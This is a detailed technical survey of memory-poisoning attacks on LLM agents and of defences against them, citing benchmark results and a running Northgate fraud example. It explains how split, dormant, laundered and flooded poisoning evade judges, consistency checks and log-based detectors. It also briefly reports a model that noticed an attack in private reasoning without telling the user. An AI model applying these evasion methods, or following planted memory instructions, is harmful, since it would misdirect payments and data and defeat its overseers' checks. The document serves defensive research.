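Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested a judge whose scores control both storage and retrieval. Their agent answers questions about health records, and an attacker tries to make it use one patient's data in place of another's. A guard model checks whether each candidate memory contains dangerous code, is relevant and gives a correct answer. Software then adjusts the result for known attack patterns and produces a trust score between 0 and 1. The system doesn't store memories with low scores, and it lowers the scores of stored memories as they age until the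 agent stops retrieving them.

The researchers ran 101 poisoned queries with each of two guard models. With GPT-4o-mini, all 23 candidate memories scored 0.4 or less and the system rejected every one, including harmless ones, so no poison got in but the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned.

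Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped in the Gemini run. Every rejected memory scored 0.4 or less and every accepted one scored 1.0, so any threshold between those values would have given the same result. Lowering trust in memories as they age doesn't help either, because poisoned and harmless memories of the same age lose trust at the same rate. The system could even check answers against the dataset's correct answers, which a working agent wouldn't have. Both guard models are old, and each run used the same model as agent and guard, so a newer or separate guard might do better.

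Attackers can also hide where a claim came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering. The false claim can reach memory through the agent's own summary, through a trusted tool that repeats it, or with invented corroboration. Across eight models, 68% of laundered claims got past a defence that scores content for trust. This result favours the rival defence that the paper promotes, which is based on a record's origin. The paper also reports that one judge call takes about two seconds, which is acceptable for a write in the background but slow for a check on every retrieval.

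### What a judge can compare

Judges still have an advantage over classifiers because they can use the meaning of a text. Without any adaptation, the judge PromptArmor found 42.5% of weak-signal attacks with very few false alarms, while the classifier PIGuard found 18.3%. A judge can flag a network guide that sends staff to an unfamiliar site to re-enter their passwords, because such a guide has no good reason to do so, even if it never mentions memory.

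The model that writes an agent's memory can also act as a judge. When Wang and colleagues attacked HERMES, Claude Opus 4.6 decided what to store, and the attack succeeded only 12% of the time. In another test, separate memory software wrote the memories and the same model only answered questions, and the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different false memories, but it suggests that a cautious model helps most when it decides what to store.

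A security team that logs replies could also search them for refusals, which would reveal attacks on Sonnet 4.6 much more often than on GPT-5.5. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of conversation memories, Sonnet openly refused in 41.9% of the cases where it stored nothing, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. In one published example, GPT-5.5 recognised the attack in its private reasoning but didn't tell the user.

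A judge can also compare a record with its source, if the software kept the source. For example, if a record says the user prefers a certain brand, but the user never mentioned it and the claim came from an uploaded document, a judge given the conversation, the document and the record can detect the mismatch. This comparison should work well against the invented preferences in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, though nobody seems to have measured its benefit for agent memory. It wouldn't catch the Northgate record, because the agent accurately copied the address from a false page.

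Newer models are still vulnerable to memory poisoning. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), false memories spread from one user's assistant to another's through poisoned shared documents. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model than any in the tests above. A judge built on a model from late 2026 would probably understand suspicious text better than PromptArmor's Llama 3.1, but there seem to be no published tests of one on memory poisoning.

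## Why do some harmful memories pass a check of each record?

The false Northgate address can pass a check because it looks true. Other attacks pass because no single record seems harmful when the agent stores it. In split poisoning, an attacker spreads a falsehood over several records that each look harmless. In dormant poisoning, a record affects the agent only in a particular later situation. The main test of both is the *MemPoison* benchmark of July 2026, which is unrelated to the trigger attack of the same name. *MemPoison* concludes that checks made when a record is stored have structural blind spots for both attacks. Its results support this fairly well for split poisoning but only weakly for dormant poisoning.

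### Three levels of attack

The benchmark has 1,227 cases. Each consists of some genuine background records, one or more poisoned statements, and a later task that shows whether the poison worked. The statements reach the agent through a user, a tool or another agent. The cases fall into three levels:

- A single harmful record (353 cases). For example, the attacker says that the production service has moved to a new address, which the attacker controls.
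- Split poisoning (253 cases). The attacker makes three statements on different occasions: the team has two deployment environments, the new one responds faster, and the new one has this address.
- Dormant poisoning (621 cases). The attacker tells the agent to send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address. Nothing happens until somebody asks for that report.

None of the three statements in the split example is an instruction to use the new address. When someone asks it to deploy software, an agent that retrieves all three can infer that it should use that address.

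The researchers ran every case with and without the poisoned statements, on ten models from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. They used three kinds of memory store: one that keeps whole passages, one that breaks them into single facts, and one that stores both passages and summaries. For each task, the software retrieved the three records that shared the most words with the request. A program compared the wording of the agent's answer with the correct answer and the one the attacker wanted.

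The researchers checked this program against human reviewers on a sample of 800 answers. The two agreed on 98% of the answers that were clearly correct or clearly corrupted. But the program counted 63 answers as corrupted when the reviewers had called them ambiguous, so the corruption rates are probably somewhat too high.

Without a defence, poisoning corrupted 62.6% of answers on average. The rate was lowest for GPT-4o (54.7%) and highest for GPT-5 (66.9%), so a more capable model gave no protection. The type of memory store mattered about as much. The rate was 67.9% when the store held whole passages and 56.6% when it held single facts, perhaps because splitting a statement can separate the false part from the words that would retrieve it.

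### What the defences stopped

The table shows the share of corrupted answers, averaged over the ten models. The last column shows how often agents answered correctly when there was no poison.

| Defence | All cases | Single record | Split | Dormant | Correct without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Perplexity filter | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
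| Source-trust ranking | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Model judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Combined defences | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check compares a new record with trusted records already in memory and computes a risk:

risk = 0.45 × overlap + 0.35 × mismatch + 0.20 × update

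Overlap measures how many words the two records share, from 0 to 1. Mismatch is 1 if the records contain different domains, email addresses or similar details. Update is 1 if the new record contains a word such as "replace" or "switch". The software rejects a record whose risk exceeds 0.58.

Suppose memory already holds Northgate's genuine payment contact. The false record gives a different email address, which adds 0.35 to its score, but it contains no update word. The software would therefore reject it only if the overlap exceeded (0.58 − 0.35) / 0.45, or about 0.51. If memory held no earlier contact for Northgate, the false record would contradict nothing and would be stored.

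The model judge is Qwen3-8B, a small model that is given the new record, its source and a summary of existing memory. The combined defences supplement the consistency check with a filter for records that look unlike the rest of memory and a ranking that favours trusted sources at retrieval. Neither the judge nor the combined defences check a record entirely in isolation, so a scanner that did might perform worse on split poisoning.

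The perplexity filter did more harm than good. It cut correct answers on ordinary tasks from 94.4% to 61.3% and still left 58.6% of answers corrupted under attack. A language model assigns low probability to part numbers, server addresses and configuration settings. Single-record corruption rose, possibly because the filter had removed the true record and left the false one.

The other defences seem to barely reduce accuracy, but the last column doesn't measure how many harmless records they reject. In the runs without poison, memory contains only the background records, which the consistency check admits without inspecting, so the check could reject every later update and still score about 94%.

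As a separate control, the researchers rejected every update on tasks that depended on a genuine one. This reduced corruption to 3.7%, but the agents answered only 2.2% of those tasks correctly. The researchers report no false-positive rate for the practical defences. However, they set adjustable thresholds to keep about 85% of harmless memories in a calibration set, so the design allowed for losing about 15%.

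### Measuring what one record does

To find out which records caused an answer, the researchers removed records from the retrieved set and ran the same request again. They gave each answer a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched what the attacker wanted. The influence of one record is the drop in that score when the record is missing:

influence of A = score with all records − score without A

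For two records, the interaction compares the two separate drops with the drop from removing both:

interaction = influence of A + influence of B − drop without A and B

Suppose the agent gives the attacker's answer only when it has both fragments. With both, the score is 1. Without either one, it falls to 0, so each fragment has an influence of 1. Removing both also lowers the score by 1, which makes the interaction 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Other arrangements give different results:

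| How the records work | Influence of A | Influence of B | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds half the effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The bottom row shows a case that investigators could miss. If an attacker has stored the same falsehood twice, removing only one copy changes nothing, so a test that removes one record at a time would wrongly mark both as harmless.

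In the split cases, removing the fragments together lowered the score by 0.478 on average. The average interaction was 0.176, which is positive, as expected if the fragments depend on each other, but well below the ideal case. For dormant records, the researchers subtracted a record's influence in an ordinary situation from its influence in the situation that triggers it, and the average difference was 0.242. Removing the poison corrected 95.7% of corrupted answers in single-record cases, 88.9% in split cases and 92.2% in dormant cases.

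This method is better suited to investigating an incident than to screening memory. The researchers knew which records were poisoned and what a bad answer would look like, yet this analysis still took 11 days on four high-end graphics processors, compared with 3 days for the main tests. A security team that knew only the bad answer would have to test every record and every pair. That takes 7 runs for three retrieved records and 56 for ten, including the original run.

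### Where the attacks failed

The researchers also recorded how far each attack got when a write-time defence was running. On average, these defences blocked 40.2% of single harmful records before storage, while 25.8% reached the model and influenced its answer. Among dormant records, 47.2% reached the model and influenced its answer. "Influenced" here means only that removing the record lowered the score, so not all of these answers were corrupted.

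Split attacks often failed because the software didn't retrieve all the fragments together. This happened in 38.6% of cases, even though every fragment had got into memory. When the software did retrieve them together, they influenced the answer 83.6% of the time. An agent that retrieves more records per request is therefore more exposed, and corruption from split attacks rose sharply as the researchers increased the number of records retrieved.

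A large memory store helps the defender because the fragments compete with more records for retrieval. With GPT-5, the Mem0 memory service and embedding-based search, split corruption fell from 38.0% with 50 background records to 8.1% with 500. Dormant corruption fell only from 50.6% to 32.3%, because a dormant attack needs just one record to be retrieved.

The same reasoning explains the odd results for source-trust ranking. This defence keeps every record but multiplies its relevance by a trust weight, such as 0.7 for a user's statement, 0.4 for a tool's output and 0.3 for a message from another agent, then retrieves the top three. Pushing one fragment down to fourth place can break a split attack, which is probably why split corruption fell from 51.7% to 17.0%. A single harmful record needs only one of the three places, and the ranking barely reduced that kind of attack. The ranking might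 not help with Northgate either, because a record about payment queries would be highly relevant to a request to settle a Northgate invoice.

Some defences miss dormant poisoning because they check the wrong place. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a rule with a delayed trigger entered memory in all 2,520 attack runs. None of the defences tested inspected the memory write, and the filters that screened documents beforehand didn't remove the attack. The agent later retrieved the rule in every run where it could search its memory.

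### How structural is the blind spot?

MemPoison's researchers argue that a check at the time of writing can't see harm that appears only later. Dormant corruption does remain the most common kind under most of the defences. But it also started much higher, at 76.7%, so the fairer comparison is how much of each kind a defence removed:

| Defence | Single record | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
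| Consistency check | 89% | 56% | 64% |
| Model judge | 73% | 57% | 75% |
| Combined defences | 91% | 77% | 82% |

The judge did as well on dormant records as on single harmful ones, which makes sense because some dormant records are openly suspicious when the agent writes them. For example, a rule to send hidden copies of a financial report to an outside address is alarming whenever it is written. The consistency check did worse, but it looks for contradictions, and a new rule about a report may not contradict anything in memory. A judge can flag a record without finding a contradiction.

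The evidence on split poisoning is stronger, because both write-time checks removed little more than half of it. Human reviewers had also discarded 1,007 of 2,575 candidate cases, mostly single records that were too obvious or unrealistic. Keeping them would probably have widened the gap. Even so, the fragments aren't always harmless on their own. The last statement in the deployment example contains the attacker's address, and a company that keeps a list of its own domains could reject it without seeing the other two. An attacker also has to get every fragment past the check. If each of three fragments has an independent 80% chance of passing, all three pass about 51% of the time.

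A check of each record has a structural blind spot only if records that are all true can still cause harm. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemForm* by changing which genuine experiences an agent kept. For instance, an agent might keep the records of a supplier's three punctual deliveries and lose those of five late ones. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, such selections corrupted 68.9% of answers that the model otherwise got right. A model judge lowered this only to 68.2%. When the agent learned from all the experiences instead, it gave the expected answer 96.2% of the time, up from 28.8%.

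The stored text contains no false record for a check to find. However, Pan and colleagues chose the selections themselves and did not test whether an outsider could make a working agent forget the right records. That would probably be much harder than planting a false one.

### Checking records when the agent retrieves them

A check at retrieval can use information that didn't exist when each record was written. It has the current request, so it can detect that a dormant rule is about to apply. It can also examine the retrieved fragments together.

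Besides the two-judge screen for new memories described earlier, *When Agents Remember Too Much* adds a screen at retrieval. A language model compares each retrieved record with the current request and excludes records that are irrelevant or contain instructions. This should stop the rule about hidden copies, but it would also exclude a genuine rule, such as one to copy the finance department on large orders. Because the model assesses each record separately, it may still miss an attack split across several records.

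Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, compare records with one another. Their defence works in four steps:

1. The agent retrieves several records, four in most of the tests.
2. A model reasons about the request once for each record, using only that record and the current conversation.
3. A judge summarises the common line of reasoning and drops any record whose reasoning departs from it.
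4. The software saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" and checks the agent's final plan against past lessons.

The headline cut in attack success of over 95% applies to the retrieval stage in the most favourable tests. On an agent that answers questions about health records, the attack's success at retrieval fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The attack still produced the attacker's final result 6% to 36% of the time, depending on the model and search method. On a general question-answering agent, it did so 18% to 43% of the time. The success rate of a different attack, which poisons memory through ordinary-looking queries, fell from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini.

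Retrieving more records made the defence stronger. In one health-records setup, the attack's final success rate was 42.1% with two records and 4.3% with eight, presumably because a malicious record is easier to spot among more legitimate ones. But a company worried about split poisoning faces a trade-off, because retrieving more records also makes the fragments more likely to be retrieved together.

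A-MemGuard was not tested on split poisoning, and its design doesn't fit the problem well because it never draws a conclusion from two records together before deciding which to drop. In the deployment example, "the new environment responds faster" doesn't lead to a harmful conclusion by itself, and that conclusion might appear only after every fragment has passed the check.

Comparing records has other weaknesses. If memory holds only one record of a Northgate contact, there is nothing to compare it with. If a supplier changes its bank details, the check may reject the one correct record because three old ones contradict it. An attacker can also supply the majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that insert few records but fails when an attacker floods memory with forged records that agree with each other. *Proof-of-Execution Memory*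 (2026) makes the same objection to defences that look for unusual records.

A-MemGuard performed worse in an outside test than in the original one. When Pan and colleagues adapted it to their benchmark, average attack success fell from 58.8% to 50.6%. Nearly all the improvement came from attacks that change the order in which an agent processes its experiences, where success fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. Attack success rose by one percentage point for selective memories of true events. The adaptation may have weakened the defence, but the result is a good reason not to rely on the 95% figure.

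### Reading the whole set, and what it costs

A model that reads all the retrieved records at once is the check that best fits split poisoning. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) includes an auditor of this type, which returns a cleaned version of the set. Wei and colleagues used a similar auditor, running on older models, for comparison. Attacks on the health-records agent still reached their final goal in 72% to 100% of cases. Those attacks weren't split, however, and there seem to be no published results for a whole-set check on split poisoning.

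A checker could also examine records beyond those that one request retrieves. *FragBench* (2026) studies harmful projects that a user splits into innocent-looking requests, and supports a detector that links one user's requests in a graph. A memory scanner could similarly link records that mention the same new address and send them to a judge as a group.

Any retrieval check has to run on the final text that the model will receive. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes an example from a memory system that retrieves facts and then adds past episodes linked to them. None of the 12 facts the search returned contained the poison, but one of the 7 linked episodes did, so a check of the search results alone would have missed it.

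Retrieval checks also add more overhead than write checks, because they run on every request. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that its filter for new records adds about 2 milliseconds per write. A-MemGuard adds work to every request, and the amount grows with the number of records retrieved. On the health-records tests, it raised token use from about 3,600 to 7,800. Accuracy on ordinary health questions fell in three of four setups, by as much as 11.7 percentage points.

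A simpler retrieval judge uses fewer tokens but can still withhold useful memories. In Bhowmik's test on harmless conversations, one such judge increased token use by 3.0%, twice the increase from a judge that checked each turn of the conversation before storage. The retrieval judge dropped only 2.2% of the memories it checked, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A blind audit of 50 sampled drops found only 2 justified. The judge was not given the question or the conversation the memory came from. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, which would use more tokens.

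Some cross-checking can happen before retrieval. *Before It Persists* describes a system that first stores an observation as evidence and treats it as a belief only when it has enough independent support and conflicts with nothing. Under that rule, the Northgate address would remain unconfirmed evidence because it came from one web page. Many true facts that an agent learns from a single source would also remain unconfirmed, and the agent would need a rule for what it may do with them until they are confirmed.

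## Can an agent's logged actions reveal a poisoned memory?

A plausible false address can pass every check that reads the text of a record. A detection rule could instead examine the agent's actions. To email the wrong person because of a poisoned record, an agent has to retrieve the address from memory and then send the email. The rule could therefore flag any memory retrieval followed by a risky action, using only the names and times of logged tool calls. This catches nearly every attack of one kind, but it flags too many harmless sessions to be used as an alarm.

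### The same sequence in two sessions

Suppose the purchasing agent reads its memory through a tool. On 23 March it emails the false Northgate address. The next day another clerk asks it to check a delivery date with a different supplier, whose contact in memory is genuine.

| Logged tool call | Poisoned session, 23 March | Harmless session, 24 March |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search memory | Returns the attacker's address | Returns the supplier's real address |
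| 2. Draft email | Asks to confirm a bank account | Asks to confirm a delivery date |
| 3. Send email | Goes to the attacker | Goes to the supplier |

The agent makes the same calls in the same order in both cases, and only the contents of the calls differ. A rule that uses only names and times can't detect the difference.

### Why the retrieval comes first

The main evidence comes from a follow-up to *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, the experiment in which a delayed rule entered memory in all 2,520 attack runs. The same researcher published the follow-up in June 2026 and later withdrew several of its claims in a revision. In the basic attack, a document contains a false company policy requiring certain emails to be sent to an outside address. The agent saves the policy as a memory, then retrieves and follows it in a later session.

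The researcher first applied the simple rule (a retrieval before a sent email) to the 2,520 earlier runs. It flagged 1,879 of the 1,919 successful attacks, or 97.9%, and 40 of the 601 runs in which the attack failed. Those 601 runs also involved poisoned memory, so they can't be used to estimate how often the rule would flag ordinary work. A trained classifier with 19 features did slightly better, but the runs contained only 22 distinct combinations of those features, and a lookup table of the 22 combinations performed just as well.

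The study then tested whether an attack could succeed without an earlier retrieval. In eight sets of tests on four models, the agent could reach the attacker's address only through logged tool calls. The tests produced 289 eligible successes across 87 scenario configurations (combinations of details such as the task, the wording and the attacker's address). In all 289, the retrieval came before the harmful email or file share.

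This is almost logically necessary. In most of the tests, the agent could list the names of stored facts but not their contents, so it had to either retrieve a record to learn the outside address or guess it. The prompts also made retrieval more likely. In the file-sharing tests, which accounted for 112 of the 289 successes, the prompt told the agent to check its stored rules.

Even so, the study doesn't certify that exceptions occur less than 10% of the time. The researcher ran many configurations several times, and repeated runs of one configuration nearly always follow the same sequence. Ten such runs are closer to one observation than to ten, so the study counts configurations instead. If a test finds no exceptions in *n* configurations, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is:

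upper bound = 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

To bring this bound below 10%, a test needs at least 35 configurations. The largest test had 33, which gives 10.4%, and the smallest had seven, which gives 35.4%. Combining the two file-sharing tests gives 35 distinct configurations and a bound of 9.9%, but the researcher kept to a registered plan to judge those tests separately. Pooling all 87 configurations would give about 4%, but would mix different models, memory tools and harmful actions.

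The missing certificate matters little in practice. A company has more to fear from attacks that need no logged retrieval at all.

### When the software does the retrieving

Implicit retrieval removes the logged call that the rule looks for. The follow-up study compared it with retrieval through a tool, using GPT-4.1:

| How the agent gets the record | Successful attacks | Successful attacks flagged |
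|---|---|---|
| The agent searches memory with a tool | 39 of 60 | 39 of 39 |
| Software adds search results to the prompt | 57 of 60 | 0 of 57 |

The zero was almost guaranteed, because the second design produced no retrieval call for the detector to use. The attack still worked 95% of the time, which is more informative. The two designs used different agent software, so implicit retrieval may not be why the attack succeeded more often.

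Many memory systems can work this way. *MemoryDojo* tested five open-source ones, including Mem0 and Letta, in a setup where software retrieves memory before each session and adds it to the user's request. As with HERMES, a log of the agent's own tool calls would show no memory retrieval for any of the five.

An attack may still leave a trace if the agent writes to memory through a tool. The follow-up study examined 28 successful attacks that had no logged retrieval. In 24 of them, the agent saved a memory before sending the email. When the researcher repeated the tests and logged what the agent saved, the saved text contained the attacker's instruction in all 37 flagged attacks. But the agent also saved a memory before sending an email in 22 of 33 harmless sessions. When the agent had no memory tools, checking for a save before a send caught none of 53 successful attacks.

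Developers can restore the missing evidence by having the software log its own retrievals. But the rule would then flag every HERMES session with an email, because HERMES loads memory before it sends any email. The log becomes useful when it also identifies the records that the software loaded. Those details also make the log sensitive, since they show what each agent read about whom, so a company has to decide who may search it.

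In new tests, having the attacker's rule in its prompt didn't stop Gemini 2.5 Pro from making a logged retrieval of the same rule from memory. The rule was always in the prompt, and the agent retrieved it in all 108 sessions where the memory store also held it, and in none where the store didn't. The researcher had originally believed that agents stop looking up a rule once it is in the prompt, but later withdrew this claim. The prompts told the agent to consult its memory, so an agent without that instruction might behave differently.

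### Why the signal fails as an alarm

To measure false alarms, the researcher gave 13 models harmless tasks in 4,160 sessions. For example, an agent might look up a project deadline and email it to the team. The detector flagged 24.7% of sessions when looking something up was optional and 57.6% when the task required it. In these tests, the trained classifier behaved exactly like the simple rule, flagging every session in which a retrieval came before a sent email and no others.

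How often the detector flagged a session depended heavily on whether the model checked its memory before sending an email. The detector flagged no sessions with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which sent their emails without looking anything up. It flagged 76% to 100% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tended to check their memory first. Checking a stored fact before acting on it is usually good practice, so a more careful agent will often cause more false alarms.

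These habits also change with the memory tool. GPT-4.1 looked something up first in 33 of 40 harmless sessions when the tool searched by meaning, but never when it had to request a fact by its exact name. A company could go from no false alarms to flagging most of its sessions by changing how its agent searches memory.

If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alerts would be correct, or about 25 false alarms for every real attack detected. This assumes a false-positive rate of 24.7%, the lowest of the overall rates. At a false-positive rate of 57.6%, 1.69% of alerts would be correct.

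A rule that flags only emails sent outside the company raised no false alarms in the 4,160 harmless sessions, because every email in them went to a colleague. The researcher then ran 200 sessions in which the agent had a legitimate reason to write to a client, vendor or auditor. The agents sent 129 of these emails, and the rule flagged all of them because they went outside the company. Requiring both an outside recipient and an earlier retrieval still flagged 58 of the 129, or 45%. Neither rule would be much use as an alarm in a purchasing office, where writing to suppliers is most of the job.

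An earlier version of the study recommended the retrieval signal as a lightweight first filter, followed by a check on the recipient. The researcher has withdrawn that recommendation and writes that the study offers no configuration ready to deploy. An appendix still recommends a version that raises a warning before the email is sent, although it notes that this version has the same false-alarm problem. The withdrawal in the main text should carry more weight.

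The detector can also fail without anyone noticing. It recognises memory retrievals by the tool's name, and in one test the memory tool had a different name from the one in the training data. The detector flagged none of 38 successful attacks on GPT-4.1. After the researcher mapped the tool names for it, it flagged 33. A routine update that renames a tool could stop the detection rule from working while the logs continue to arrive normally.

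An alert can fire even when the agent does no harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini each retrieved the attacker's rule before sending an email in all 20 attack sessions, but neither sent anything to the attacker. These alerts could still help a team find a poisoned record before another model acts on it.

An agent's memory can also be poisoned without causing a harmful action. In another test with GPT-4.1, the software retrieved the poisoned record as its top result nearly every time. The attack succeeded in all 60 sessions about following up a meeting and in none of the 60 sessions about a compliance report. A security team that watched only the compliance report sessions would see nothing wrong, even though the poisoned record was in the agent's prompt each time.

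### Working back from a suspicious action

The same log is much more useful to an investigator who already has a suspicious action. Suppose Northgate calls in April to say that it never received a payment, and the purchasing office finds the email to the unfamiliar address. The investigator can then examine that one session instead of looking for an attack among several thousand. They need to find which record supplied the address, and the session may have retrieved only a few records. The retrieval signal's high false-positive rate matters much less here, because the investigator didn't use that signal to choose the session.

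*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) works through a case of this kind. An attacker disguises a command that deletes the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule, and the agent stores it. The audit proceeds backwards from the damage:

1. It starts with the tool call that deleted the files and finds the command in the call's input.
2. It finds the same command in a long-term memory that the agent had retrieved.
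3. It traces that memory to the original write, when the agent had mistaken outside text for the user's preference.

This constructed example shows that the method can work, but not how often it would. The case is also relatively easy because the command stayed the same from the write to the deletion.

A log of tool names alone isn't enough to reveal a poisoned memory. In the tests where only the prompt contained the attacker's rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked up a stored fact in 15 of 108 sessions. In ten of those sessions it retrieved only unrelated facts, and in four it asked for facts that didn't exist. In the remaining session, it retrieved the attacker's address, which it had just saved to memory itself. If the log contained only tool names, all 15 sessions would look like an agent consulting its memory before acting. A log that also included the record ID and the returned text would distinguish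 these cases.

The record behind a harmful action may also be a copy of an earlier poisoned record. *MemoryDojo* describes how an agent that acts on a poisoned record can save an account of what it did, which creates a new record with the same poison. The benchmark separates the original from later copies by comparing the memory store before and after the session in which the poison first arrived. A company is unlikely to have snapshots from exactly those times, but an investigator can still trace the copies back to the original if the logs show which earlier records each record came from.

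### Adding the contents of tool calls

Detectors do considerably better when they can read what the agent sent to each tool and what came back. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured the difference on attacks that altered a tool's inputs, its outputs, or both, rather than on memory poisoning. A detector that used only tool names, the length of each response and a short code computed from the inputs had an AUROC of 0.64, not far above chance.

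The same type of detector reached 0.917 when it used embeddings of the inputs and outputs instead. It detected 76.9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10.7% of harmless sessions. With the same text, XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, detected 92.7% of attacks with 7.1% false positives.

The embedding-based detector caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both a tool's input and its output, but just 36.8% of those that changed only the input, such as a single file path. Input-only attacks most resemble Northgate, where the poisoned email differs from a genuine one mainly in its address, so a detector like this could easily miss it.

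The higher figures may also overstate how well detection works. The harmless sessions came from eight language models but the attack sessions all came from one, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's writing style. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the embedding-based detector found 64.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 26.4% of harmless sessions.

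Zavrak also found that an easy mistake in testing can make a weak detector look strong. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the AUROC of the detector without contents rose from 0.64 to 0.898, because it had learned which tools went with which tasks. A company considering such a detector should ask whether the vendor tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

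### Comparing actions with the user's request

A detector can also check whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) tested this on general anomalies in agents' behaviour. Its first method averaged the embeddings of all the agent's steps, ignoring their order, and looked for unusual averages. The F1 score stayed below 0.70 because one bad step had little effect on the average. Training a model to match each task with a suitable series of steps raised F1 to about 0.82, but the model transferred poorly between log formats.

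This comparison would probably not help with Northgate. A clerk asks the agent to settle an invoice, and the agent writes to the supplier's payment contact, so the action fits the request. The comparison should work better when a poisoned record makes the agent do something unrelated, such as sending a financial report to a stranger after the user asked for a meeting summary.

Another possible signal is whether the company has written to an address before. The false Northgate address would be new, but so would the address of any new supplier. There seem to be no published measurements of how well this signal detects memory poisoning.

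### Linking records to the actions they support

The most direct approach is to record which memories an agent had in front of it when it took a sensitive action, and where those memories came from. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, use these links to block actions instead of raising alerts:

1. The software signs each record and saves its trust level and its parent records.
2. It gives each parent a weight for how much it influenced the new record.
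3. If an untrusted parent's weight is above a set threshold, the new record becomes untrusted too.
4. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, a gate checks the memories that support it and refuses if any of them is untrusted.

The researchers tested the design on three simulated memory-poisoning attacks. All three succeeded without a defence, signatures alone stopped one, and the full design stopped all three. The simulation followed a fixed script and made no calls to a real language model, so it tests the gate's logic but not how an agent would behave. They also ran six banking attacks with a real model, in a set-up they had deliberately made vulnerable. All six succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with the gate. Under the normal settings, only one of the six succeeded without a defence.

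The method depends on estimating how much one record influenced another, and the estimated influence can shrink as an agent summarises its own summaries. In one simulation, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each further step, so by the fifth step it was 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would drop the link to the untrusted source. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would keep the link, but it would also include other weak links, so more ordinary memories would be treated as untrusted.

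Ouyang and Hou report no loss of usefulness in their scripted tests, but a purchasing office would be a harder case. The gate would stop a payment based on the false Northgate address because the address came from an outside web page. It would also stop a payment based on Northgate's genuine address if the agent had learned it from the same website. In such cases, the design lets the software replace the untrusted value with one from an authorised source. Here that could be the supplier database, if Northgate's entry is up to date.

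## How many false alarms does memory scanning produce?

A scanner that looks for poisoned records will probably raise far more false alarms than correct alerts, even if it did well in tests. Nearly everything an agent writes to memory is harmless, so wrongly flagging a small share of the harmless records can produce more alerts than catching most of the few poisoned ones.

### From detection rate to precision

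Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on three numbers: the share of records that are bad (*b*), the detection rate (*d*) and the false-positive rate (*f*). Of all records, a share *b* × *d* are bad and trigger an alert, and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* are harmless and trigger one anyway. Therefore:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents make 36,000 memory writes a day and 1 in 10,000 is poisoned. The scanner detects 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

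- There are 3.6 poisoned records a day, and the scanner flags about 3 of them.
- There are about 35,996 harmless records, and it flags about 360 of them.
- Precision is 3.24 / (3.24 + 360), or about 0.9%.

Reviewing every alert at five minutes each would take about 30 hours a day. Detecting every poisoned record would raise precision only to 1%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one mistake in 11,000 harmless records.

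Axelsson (2000) brought this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both intrusions and misfired on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it misfired on 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be correct. From studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, Axelsson concluded that most people would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts were false. There were no such studies of security staff.

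Test sets can hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. In *MemSentry* (2026), a framework for detecting memory poisoning, 30% of the 1,000 test scenarios are attacks. On that mix, the scanner in the example would have about 97% precision. Nobody knows what share of records is poisoned in a typical company, but it could be well below 1 in 10,000.

### Why alerts for sensitive data are more workable

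Suppose the same company runs a rule for sensitive data, and 2% of records truly match it. With the same detection and false-positive rates, the rule produces 648 correct and 353 false alerts a day, a precision of about 65%. Half the alerts would still be correct at a false-positive rate of 1.8%, about 200 times the limit for the poisoning scanner.

A thousand alerts a day is still too many for people to read, but software can redact card numbers automatically. The false-positive rate can also be much lower than 1% for data with a regular format. When Karunanidhi loaded 124,462 rounds of chat into Aegis, its check for secrets wrongly refused 109 of them, or 0.088%. Those rounds discussed software configuration and contained strings that looked like passwords.

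Some sensitive data is as rare as poisoning. If only 1 in 10,000 records contains a working API key, a rule with a 1% false-positive rate would be nearly useless for finding it. An exact match against the company's own keys would work much better because it rarely produces false alarms.

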